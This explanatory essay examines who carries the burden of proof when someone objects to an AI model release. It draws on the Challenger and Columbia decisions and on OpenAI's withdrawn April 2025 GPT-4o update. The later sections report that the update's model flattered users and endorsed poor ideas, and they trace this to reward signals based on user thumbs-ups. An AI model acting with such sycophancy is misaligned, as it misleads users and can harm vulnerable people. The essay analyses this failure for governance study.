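# The burden of proof when someone objects to an AI model launch

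## What the burden of proof means in a launch decision

When a developer is deciding whether to release a new AI model or a new version of an old one, the burden of proof is the duty to make the case for or against release. Whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The term comes from law, where judges need a way to decide disputes that the evidence doesn't settle. Launch meetings also place the burden on one side, though often nobody has written down which.

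Suppose a company plans to release an update to its chat model tomorrow. The test scores are good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. At the last meeting, a tester who has spent two days talking to the model says it seems wrong. It agrees too readily, even when she talks nonsense on purpose. She has no measurement of this. The chair asks her, "Can you show it will do harm?" She can't, and the company releases the update as planned.

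In another version of the meeting, the scores and the tester are the same, but the chair asks the product lead, "Can we show it is safe enough?" The product lead has results for mathematics, coding and chat, but none on whether the model agrees with nonsense, so the update has to wait.

The people in the second meeting knew nothing more than those in the first, but the chair moved the burden of proof from the objector to the launch side. The objector is anyone who raises a concern about the release, whether or not they ask for a delay. The launch side is the people who propose releasing the model on the planned date.

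### What the chair can change

New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* quotes a law dictionary as saying that the burden of proof determines which party loses when there is no evidence or "when the answer is simply too difficult to find". The second case is the usual one in a launch meeting. But *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a decision-maker can apply a burden of proof only after recognising that the evidence falls short. A chair who thinks the good scores have already answered the tester's objection will therefore not apply it.

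The burden of production is a lighter duty, to bring enough evidence for a question to be examined at all. Our chair might ask the tester for three saved conversations before giving her a place on the agenda. A stricter chair might want the same fault in several hundred prompts, and then her concern would be dismissed before anyone weighed it, even if the launch side carried the burden of proof. *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, traced the distinction to an 1833 Massachusetts case in which the burden of proof stayed where it began, while the duty to produce evidence passed to the other party once the first had made a plausible case. So once the tester presents her conversations, the launch side has to answer her, whoever carries the burden of proof.

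The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards: a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) for disputes over money, "clear and convincing" evidence for matters such as fraud or deportation, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt for crimes. The chair could likewise ask the tester to show that harm is certain, likely, or only realistically possible.

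The default is what happens, launch or hold, when nobody has proved anything. Once the arguments are over, the default follows from who has the burden of proof. Until then it is a separate choice, and it tends to be set implicitly by the release schedule. If the update goes out at nine unless somebody stops it, the default is launch, and a tester still collecting conversations at ten is too late. If nothing goes out until the chair signs, the default is hold, and the tester can have the burden of proof and still get her two days.

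American special-education law has this combination. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that parents who challenge a school's plan for a disabled child carry the burden of proof. But under a "stay-put" rule, the child remains in the current placement until the hearing is over.

AI developers sometimes choose to hold as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. That decision was about training, though, and a company that is strict about training can still be lax about updating a chat product.

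### Two errors, and who gets the uncertain case

A company deciding whether to launch a model can make two kinds of error. It can release a model that it should have held (a false launch), or hold a model that it could have released without the feared harm (a false hold). It has to weigh both, because it could avoid every false launch by never releasing anything. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) built a theory of organisational reliability on both kinds of error and applied it to NASA.

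A false hold can harm users by leaving them with faults that the update would have fixed. False holds are also harder to see than false launches. A false launch may lead to complaints, bad transcripts and perhaps a rollback (withdrawing the released version and restoring an earlier one), but nobody finds out what a held model would have done. A company that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore learn mostly from false launches.

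With the same evidence, changing the burden or standard of proof mostly trades the risk of releasing a harmful model against the risk of blocking a safe one. Reducing both risks takes better evidence. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court valued proof beyond a reasonable doubt because it reduces mistaken convictions, though it also lets some guilty people go free. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Court refused to require that standard before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital. Psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain enough that the state might never meet it. People arguing for a launch would face the same problem if they had to prove beyond doubt that the model would never hurt anyone, and that rule would amount to a ban on releases.

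The Schaffer case is also an unusually clear example of how the burden of proof can decide a close case. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence about the school's plan, called the case close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then decided that the burden belonged to the district and sent the case back. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

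An institution can also deliberately choose which side wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under its "true doubt" rule, the US Department of Labor decided such claims in favor of the sick or injured worker. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in Greenwich Collieries because a statute put the burden of proof on whoever sought the award.

In Schaffer, the U.S. Supreme Court thought that very few cases would be so evenly balanced that the burden of proof would decide them. That seems right for ordinary civil cases, but it depends on the standard of proof being low. Suppose everyone in the launch meeting puts the chance of serious harm at 30 percent. If the standard is "more likely than not", the tester would fail to prove harm and the launch side, at 70 percent, would succeed in proving safety, so the update goes out whoever carries the burden.

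If the standard rises to 90 percent, the tester still fails to meet it, but now the launch side does too. The update therefore goes out if the tester carries the burden and waits if the launch side does. In general, with a standard *s* above one half, the outcome depends on who carries the burden whenever the chance of harm lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. This range shrinks to a single point at *s* = 0.5 and runs from 10 to 90 percent at *s* = 0.9.

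(The percentages are a convenience. No real meeting would agree on 30, and for a grave enough harm a 10 percent chance would be far too high to accept.)

This is why the chair's choice of question mattered so much. "Can you show" sounds like a demand for near certainty, which neither side had. Test results often leave a case inside that band. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces no harmful output on a benchmark of 520 prompts. The question is whether the model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds that it is the worse model by only 0.77, so someone who began at 50 percent would end at about 44 percent.

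### The stages before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an ordinary release process. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The company wrote the account after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that it had launched despite some testers' unease. The table shows the stages of the process as they stood that spring.

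| Stage | What happens | Could it normally block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | The model answers fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality before any user sees it | No. Staff read the scores as a proxy for usefulness |
| Safety evaluations | Staff test for dangerous help to malicious users and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide; the most capable models also face tests for severe risks and attacks by red teams | Yes, mainly over misuse. Tests for deception and hallucination served more to track progress |
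| Expert testing | Experienced staff use the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check" | No. Their impressions informed the decision |
| Small A/B test | Some users get the new version and others the old, and staff compare ratings and usage | No. Good results counted in favour of launch |
| Go or no-go decision | Those in charge weigh all of this | This is the decision itself |

A blocking criterion is a condition that the launch side must meet before the model can launch. Everywhere else in the table, a worry is one consideration among several, and the person who raises it must persuade the decision-makers. Our tester's evidence came from a stage without a blocking criterion, so she carried the burden before the chair opened the meeting, whether or not anyone intended that.

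After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the signals are qualitative and the A/B results look good. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with internal and external experts, which would include people like our tester, among the sources for its risk assessments. Being consulted does not give them the power to stop a release.

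For the most dangerous capabilities, the default was already to hold the launch. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. In September 2026, the Otago Daily Times reported a hold (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*).

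The stages now also begin earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with containment during research, moves to alignment tests and close monitoring while only staff use the model, and ends with outside release. An objector at such a company may be able to speak weeks before the final meeting, which greatly affects what she can prove.

### Why harm is hard to prove in advance

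The harm has not happened yet. Our tester has transcripts of a model agreeing with her, but she is a professional who knew she was talking nonsense. To prove harm, she must infer from those transcripts what the model will do with strangers, some of them vulnerable. If the harm is rare, she may never see it in testing. If it occurs in one conversation in 10,000, she has about a 2 percent chance of seeing it in 200 conversations, while a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases in that time. The chair is asking for evidence that would mostly become available only after people had been harmed.

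Engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were also expected to prove that it was unsafe. "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe," one of them, Brian Russell, said forty years later in a report that The Public's Radio carried. He and his colleagues could show that the risk had gone up, but not that the shuttle would fail.

Timing makes this worse, because hands-on testing needs a nearly finished model. Objections based on it therefore tend to come when the release date is close and the launch side has spent weeks or months preparing its case. With a few more days, the tester could perhaps turn her impression into a proper test, but asking for those days means asking for a hold, which is what she has to justify.

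The launch side usually controls the data and the staff. It can look at the A/B results in detail and tell an engineer to run another evaluation, while the tester has to ask for both. Outsiders have even less access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from an AI governance research group, notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. It proposes giving them access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's.

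Some writers conclude that the burden should move to developers. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) argues for this because civil society too often lacks the money, time, expertise or data to prove a fault. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) would require developers of high-risk systems to present evidence that they keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Some of this thinking also appears in developers' own publications. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It says the documentation should ideally be a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

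Unequal access does not by itself decide who should bear the burden, however. The parents in Schaffer made the same complaint about the school district, but the U.S. Supreme Court left the burden on them because the law already gave parents the school's records and an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. A company could similarly give an objector access to the logs and an engineer for a week. That would greatly reduce the inequality in data and staff, and it would also help with time if the week came before the release date, but the objector would still have to prove a harm that had not yet happened.

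## How the burden shifted before the Challenger launch and during Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch in the cold. By about 11 p.m. the company's managers had withdrawn that advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned the main participants under oath within a month of the accident, so we can trace almost remark by remark who had to prove what.

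The dispute was about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and at every joint a primary O-ring and a secondary one behind it had to keep the hot gas in. On ignition, the gas pushed the primary ring into the gap it had to seal, but the same pressure also bent the metal parts and widened the gap. Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* reproduces Thiokol's estimates that the secondary ring was probably reliable as a backup for the first 170 milliseconds and probably no use after 330.

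Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's specialists on these seals, feared that a cold primary ring would seal too late, when the secondary could no longer help. On several flights in milder weather, hot gas had already eaten into a primary ring (erosion) or leaked past it before it sealed (blow-by).

### The call of 27 January

Thiokol expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, they had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from that flight and found jet-black grease between the rings. In one joint, the grease extended along an arc of 110 degrees.

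The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Florida time and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which ran the booster programme for NASA. Thiokol's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, many by hand. Boisjoly explained why cold would delay the seal. NASA staff asked him several times to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He knew that the cold took the joint "away from goodness", and he had been trying to get better data since October.

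NASA was asking Boisjoly for evidence, but his own company, Thiokol, had been slow to help him gather it. In a report that October, he complained that the laboratory was still waiting for a function generator, a device that can control how a test machine moves. His colleague Arnold Thompson told the Commission that the team used one to reproduce the joint's real movement only after the accident.

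Someone on the line then pointed out that a flight in October 1985 also had blow-by, with the rings at 75°F (24°C). If warm rings leaked too, perhaps temperature wasn't the cause. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had leaked far worse, with blacker soot over a longer arc. When NASA pressed him again for data, he said he had none beyond the charts.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster programme at Marshall, asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, for his view. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Hardy later explained that he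 had been referring to some of the data and how Thiokol interpreted them. Lund told the Commission's investigators that Hardy's remark had made him wonder what he had missed.

Mulloy then argued that blow-by had occurred in both warm and cold weather, that NASA had known about it since the second shuttle flight and had accepted it, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary was slow. He also objected to making a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, because NASA might not fly until April under such a rule, though he could not remember exactly when he said this. One participant recalled Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy saying during the call that morning temperatures would probably be back in the fifties by Thursday. The launch was set for Tuesday, so the immediate decision was whether to wait about two days, but Mulloy was weighing the delay a permanent rule could cause.

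Kilminster asked for a five-minute break from the call. Before it began, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, said that cold was bad for both rings but worse for the primary, because the leak test had already pushed the secondary into its sealing position. He meant this as a reason for caution, but Mulloy and Hardy both took it as support for launching.

The caucus lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening.

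The managers found one argument they had not used on the call. In tests, a ring had still sealed after losing 0.125 inches of rubber, and the worst erosion on the cold flight had been 0.038 inches, which gave a margin of about three to one. Boisjoly answered that he doubted the ring would move in time to seal at all, and that the depth of erosion had never been his main worry. Kilminster conceded to the Commission that the erosion margin was the only new data in the caucus, and that Thiokol had had it all along.

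Mason polled only the managers. He told the Commission he did this because he already knew the group would not be unanimous. Brian Russell told The Public's Radio that Lund hesitated, and that Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then voted to launch.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive" and that Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Russell, who had opposed the launch in the caucus, still regrets not mentioning the dissenting view. McDonald had refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Later that night Mulloy spoke to the shuttle programme's manager about the weather at sea, where ships were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the rings.

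### Who had to prove what

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening it was looking for a way to show NASA that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not realise until several days later that the roles had switched.

McDonald had sat through many readiness reviews in which Marshall made him justify flying with even very minor defects, and he thought that was right. This meeting surprised him because he no longer had to prove he was ready to fly. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that it was up to the engineers to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

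These witnesses described the burden of proof moving to the engineers and the standard of proof rising to near certainty. With the standard that high, putting the burden on the engineers was enough to decide the case against them.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, noted that the two boosters had six of these joints, and that five sealed and one failed on the day of the accident. If Boisjoly had proved that the seals would fail, he would have been wrong about five of them. Feynman suggested that the real claim was that the probability of failure had become intolerable, and Boisjoly agreed. But the people on the call had been discussing whether temperature caused the leaks. A single warm flight with blow-by seemed to refute that explanation, but it did not show that the risk was acceptable in the cold.

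The NASA managers denied that the burden had shifted. Mulloy told the Commission that NASA had not reversed its tradition. He said that Thiokol's conclusion did not fit the other evidence, and that he had challenged its logic as he would with any conclusion. Hardy "categorically" rejected the idea that anyone had to prove the shuttle unready. Kilminster, who had changed his own recommendation, also said he had felt no such burden.

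These denials are probably sincere, but Mulloy's other testimony makes them hard to accept as accurate. The astronaut Sally Ride, another Commission member, asked him whether he had thought his data showed that a launch was safe at those temperatures. He answered "No," and said he had only recited the available data and asked Thiokol to consider its decision in light of all of it. Mason admitted that Thiokol did not have enough information to quantify the effect of the cold. So by the managers' own account, nobody had shown that the launch was safe. It went ahead because the engineers had not shown that it was dangerous.

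Formally, the default was to hold, and Thiokol did not have to prove anything. Hardy had said that he would not launch against its advice, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating that advice. It gave up this veto because its managers came to believe that they needed proof to use it. Joseph Sutter, also on the Commission, asked Lund why he hadn't simply told NASA that this was Thiokol's decision. Lund said that with hindsight he probably should have, but that he had great confidence in the people at NASA.

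### What the O-ring data could show

Both sides had weak evidence. The launch side cited four motors that Thiokol had fired on the ground with the rings at 47 to 52°F and no blow-by. But workers had first repaired holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which nobody did before a real flight. The launch side also cited two tests at 30°F in which cold gas had not leaked. Boisjoly objected that the test fixture was a solid block of metal, so it could not reproduce the widening gap that worried him.

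The engineers' limit of 53°F was also open to challenge. It was simply the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had the worst blow-by. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, asked Lund what was conservative about choosing 53 rather than 57 or 62. Lund replied that warmer seemed better based on the physics, but there was no clear dividing line.

The flight records contained better evidence, but nobody showed it to the people on the call. Thiokol's chart of O-ring temperatures listed the four ground-test motors, the coming launch and only two earlier flights, one cold and one warm. Both flights had blow-by, so temperature seemed to make no difference.

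NASA had by then recovered the boosters from 23 flights. In seven of these, at least one primary ring in the joints under discussion had erosion or blow-by. The four coldest flights, at 53, 57, 58 and 63°F, were all among the seven. Of the 19 flights at 66°F or above, only three had any damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

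C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855,

or about 1 in 250. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because it is easier to pick out "the four coldest" after seeing where the damage lies. Still, it is much stronger than anything on the charts.

Counting erosion as well as blow-by also helps. Lund told the Commission that there had been no blow-by three or four degrees above the temperature of the cold flight. He apparently meant the flight at 57°F, which did have an eroded ring.

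In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analysed all 23 flights, including those without damage. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the chance that the primary ring in a given joint suffers damage at temperature *T* (in °F), their fitted curve is

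log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *T*.

At 60°F this gives each joint about a 14 percent chance of damage, or roughly one damaged ring per flight. At 31°F, the temperature assumed for the Challenger launch, the chance is about 82 percent, or five rings out of six.

A damaged primary ring may still seal, or the secondary may hold, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chance that the damage would cause both rings to fail. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, and at about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F.

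Even with this analysis, Boisjoly could not have given NASA the proof it demanded that the motor would fail, because a 13 percent risk doesn't even make failure more likely than not. But nobody arguing for launch could have called the shuttle safe at that level of risk, so the analysis would have settled the matter if they had been required to show that it was safe, as McDonald was used to.

The estimated 2 percent risk at 60°F is also alarming. At that risk per flight, a fleet flying 24 times a year would have a 38 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in the year. Sutter suspected something similar when he told Mulloy that the seal might be "tender" even at 80°F. Waiting two days would have greatly reduced the danger to this crew but would not have made the joint safe.

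Hindsight makes the analysis look easier than it was. Dalal and colleagues knew which part had failed and which variable to examine, and they had years rather than an evening. Their figure for 31°F also depends on extending a curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight, where there were no data to check it. A different curve could fit the 23 flights about as well and give a noticeably different risk. No one could have expected the engineers to produce the 13 percent that night. But the simple count of damaged flights needed only a list of temperatures and inspection results, and either organisation could have asked for one in the roughly five hours between the first worried meeting in Utah and the main call.

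### Whether this was just NASA's usual demand for numbers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argues that Marshall's managers followed their rules that night rather than suspending them. Marshall expected every engineering claim to come with numbers, and its reviewers were hard on contractors who offered an impression instead. This culture discounted evidence like Boisjoly's soot and photographs. In her account, many of the engineers also saw that their own analysis was weak. *Power to Explore* (1999), a history of the Marshall center by Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring, takes a similar view.

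Much of the testimony supports them. Thompson admitted to the Commission that he could not explain why blow-by had occurred on a warm flight, and said that his failure to convince the managers might have been his own fault. McDonald was certain that some of the data were inconclusive. Hardy recalled that he had recently refused Thiokol's request to fly a damaged booster segment, which suggests that he did not always push for launch.

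It is not clear that money explains the reversal. The Public's Radio reports that Thiokol's contract imposed a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. But Mulloy told the Commission that the penalty was for a booster failure that endangered the shuttle, and that the contract therefore discouraged risk.

But Vaughan's account is compatible with the claim that the burden shifted, and it helps explain how this could happen without anyone noticing. In an ordinary review, the contractor claimed that its hardware was ready, and Marshall demanded numbers. If the numbers were poor, the claim failed and the hardware did not fly. On 27 January the contractor claimed that its hardware was *not* ready. Marshall made the same demand, the numbers were poor, and the claim failed. This time the result was a launch, because Kilminster had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January, in a document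 that did not mention the O-rings, and nothing else was blocking the launch. Mulloy could apply his usual rule and sincerely feel that he had changed nothing.

A neutral manager would have questioned a recommendation to launch as hard as a recommendation not to. Arthur Walker, another Commission member, asked Mulloy whether he would have questioned Kilminster if Kilminster had recommended launching from the start because the engineers had no solid data to show a problem. Mulloy said he would have insisted on a sound rationale.

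Something very similar happened when Kilminster came back from the caucus and recommended a launch. He said that the temperature data were inconclusive, and he relied on the margin for erosion and on the secondary ring. According to Boisjoly, NASA accepted this at once, without the probing questions it had asked before. Mulloy's account doesn't mention any such questions either, only the request for a written copy. Mulloy had reason to be satisfied, since Kilminster's argument was close to the one he had made himself an hour earlier, but that is also why it needed a sceptical reader. Whatever Mulloy intended, only the recommendation to hold faced hard questioning on that call.

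### Columbia: proving a need for evidence

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle, and this time the argument took place during the flight. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed what people on the ground had done between the foam strike and the breakup.

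Analysts saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where the foam hit. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers, had to judge the damage and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three separate requests for images. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, asked in an email whether they could "beg" for outside help.

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one, and ended the effort to get them on 22 January. The engineers then understood that they would have to show a "mandatory" need. They could not do this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. The board concluded that the engineers had to prove the situation unsafe, and called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it safe.

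Without pictures, the team relied partly on a computer model called Crater, which its makers had calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had tended to overestimate damage in the past. On 24 January managers heard that the analysis showed no threat to the shuttle's safe return. The large uncertainties behind that conclusion got much less attention. Boisjoly and Thompson never stopped objecting to the Challenger launch, whereas the Columbia engineers who could not get their evidence ended up supporting, at least on paper, the view that there was nothing to worry about.

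The managers' demand was also harder to justify than the one on the Challenger call. Boisjoly wanted NASA to postpone a launch, and it was reasonable to ask him for good grounds. Rocha and his colleagues only wanted images of the wing. That request should have carried at most a burden of production, which film of a large object hitting the wing would seem to meet. By asking the engineers to show a mandatory need, the managers in effect applied a burden of proof before the inquiry had begun.

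Pictures might not have saved the crew. Some people at NASA believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. But at the board's request, NASA later studied a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, which was already in preparation for its own flight. It found that a rescue would have been very difficult but possible if managers had learned of the damage early enough. Getting the pictures would have taken some staff time and perhaps interrupted the crew's work.

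### Signs that the burden has shifted

Both records come from accidents, so they don't show how often the same behaviour came before a safe flight, and none of the following signs predicts a disaster. But the signs can help people in a meeting notice that the objector has ended up with the burden of proof, although nobody decided that she should.

The easiest sign to spot is that only one side is asked for numbers. Thiokol's engineers had to defend 53°F as a limit. When McDonald suggested that NASA at least wait for 40°F, Mulloy told the Commission, he found that illogical too, because it didn't match the engineers' data. But the recommendation to launch contained no minimum temperature. When Walker asked Mason what would have happened if the rings had been at 28°F rather than 29°F, Mason said that Thiokol had looked only at the forecast temperature and had not tried to find a limit. In the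 launch meeting of the previous section, the chair would be doing the same thing by asking the tester how many users the model will harm but never asking the product lead how much flattery would be too much.

A second warning sign is when people call the evidence "inconclusive" and go straight to a launch. Evidence that is inconclusive about danger is usually also inconclusive about safety, and someone should say so before the meeting moves on. Ride made this point in the hearings, a month after the launch, when she remarked to Mason that the data had been inconclusive "and so you said go ahead". Mason said he had not meant to convey that, but then repeated that Thiokol had lacked the data to quantify the effect of the cold.

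People may also start to count past success as proof. Mulloy pointed out that NASA had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. Before Columbia's last flight, managers had accepted foam losses partly because none had endangered a shuttle in more than a hundred missions. Ham called that reasoning "lousy" in an email during the flight. A run without failures is weaker evidence than it looks, especially when conditions have changed, as they had for Challenger, whose rings were 24 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

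Sometimes the launch side treats the absence of a rule as permission. NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing one at the last minute. When Ride asked him whether there ought to have been a limit, he agreed that NASA did not have the data to know. The limit was missing because nobody had done the work, so its absence was no evidence of whether the joint was safe. Ham's search for a formal requirement had the same flaw, because a missing request would show only that the engineers had not used the right channel.

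The most serious sign that the burden has shifted is that objectors must prove their case before they can get the means to investigate it. This happened openly with Columbia. At Thiokol it happened more slowly, through months of delayed purchases and understaffed tests. By the night of the call, Boisjoly's lack of data looked like a weakness in his argument, when it was a result of the company's decisions. A chair who hears "I can't quantify it" can ask what the person would need to quantify it, whether they have already asked for it, and who turned them down.

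## Why expert testers lost to A/B results in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off. But users in a small A/B test had liked the update, and OpenAI gave their response more weight.

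We know much less about this decision than about the Challenger call, because there is no public transcript or sworn testimony. The main sources are OpenAI's own account of 2 May 2025 and a New York Times investigation from that November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

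### From HH to the rollback

Engineers built many candidate versions for the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety and tried these on some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often people returned had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

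HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to one member, the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

In the newspaper's telling, this check came after the A/B test. If so, the testers were criticising a candidate that had already won, and anyone who took their side would have had to give up the version with the best numbers. (OpenAI's published list of review steps puts expert testing before A/B tests, but doesn't say that they always happen in that order.)

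OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

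### How the training came to favour flattery

After building a base model, OpenAI trains it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The company has to decide how much each one counts.

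The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose that flattery costs an answer 2 points on the primary signal and earns it 3 points on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a share *w* of the total weight, flattery changes the overall score by

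3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2.

This is negative when *w* is below 0.4, so training discourages flattery. Above 0.4, training encourages it. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

A threshold of this kind would explain how the update could go wrong even though each change in it had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. If two changes each move the balance part of the way to the threshold, both can pass alone and still fail together. That is a reason to test the combined model for faults that did not appear when the changes were tested separately.

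OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The company had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

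### The decision, and what each test had measured

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite good evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's phrasing of the question makes launch the default. It implies that the company needed grounds to withhold the update, and the words "only" and "subjective" discount the testers' objections. On the same facts, the company could have asked whether to release a model that some of its expert testers distrusted when no test covered the behaviour that bothered them. But OpenAI wrote the question for the public a week after the release, and it may not match what anyone said at the time.

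The offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but OpenAI admits they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The safety evaluations mainly tested for misuse, so a model that tells a well-meaning user his bad idea is brilliant could easily pass them.

The A/B test recorded thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, all of which measure whether people like a model. If people like being flattered, a sycophantic model should do at least as well on these measures as an honest one. So the good result was not evidence against the testers' worry, and may even have been weak evidence for it.

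The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. The training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, and the test then counted thumbs-ups, so OpenAI was partly checking that the training had worked. OpenAI then chose the candidate that users liked best from several. If flattery earns more thumbs-ups, this method selects the most flattering candidate even when nobody intends it.

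An average over users can also hide what happens to a few of them. Later that year, after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Their reactions would barely change the average, and someone whose delusion the model had just praised might well give it a thumbs-up.

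The expert testers were the people best placed to notice the fault. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which includes a rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI says this kind of testing involves taste, and a team that has spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike a new voice that most users would reasonably prefer.

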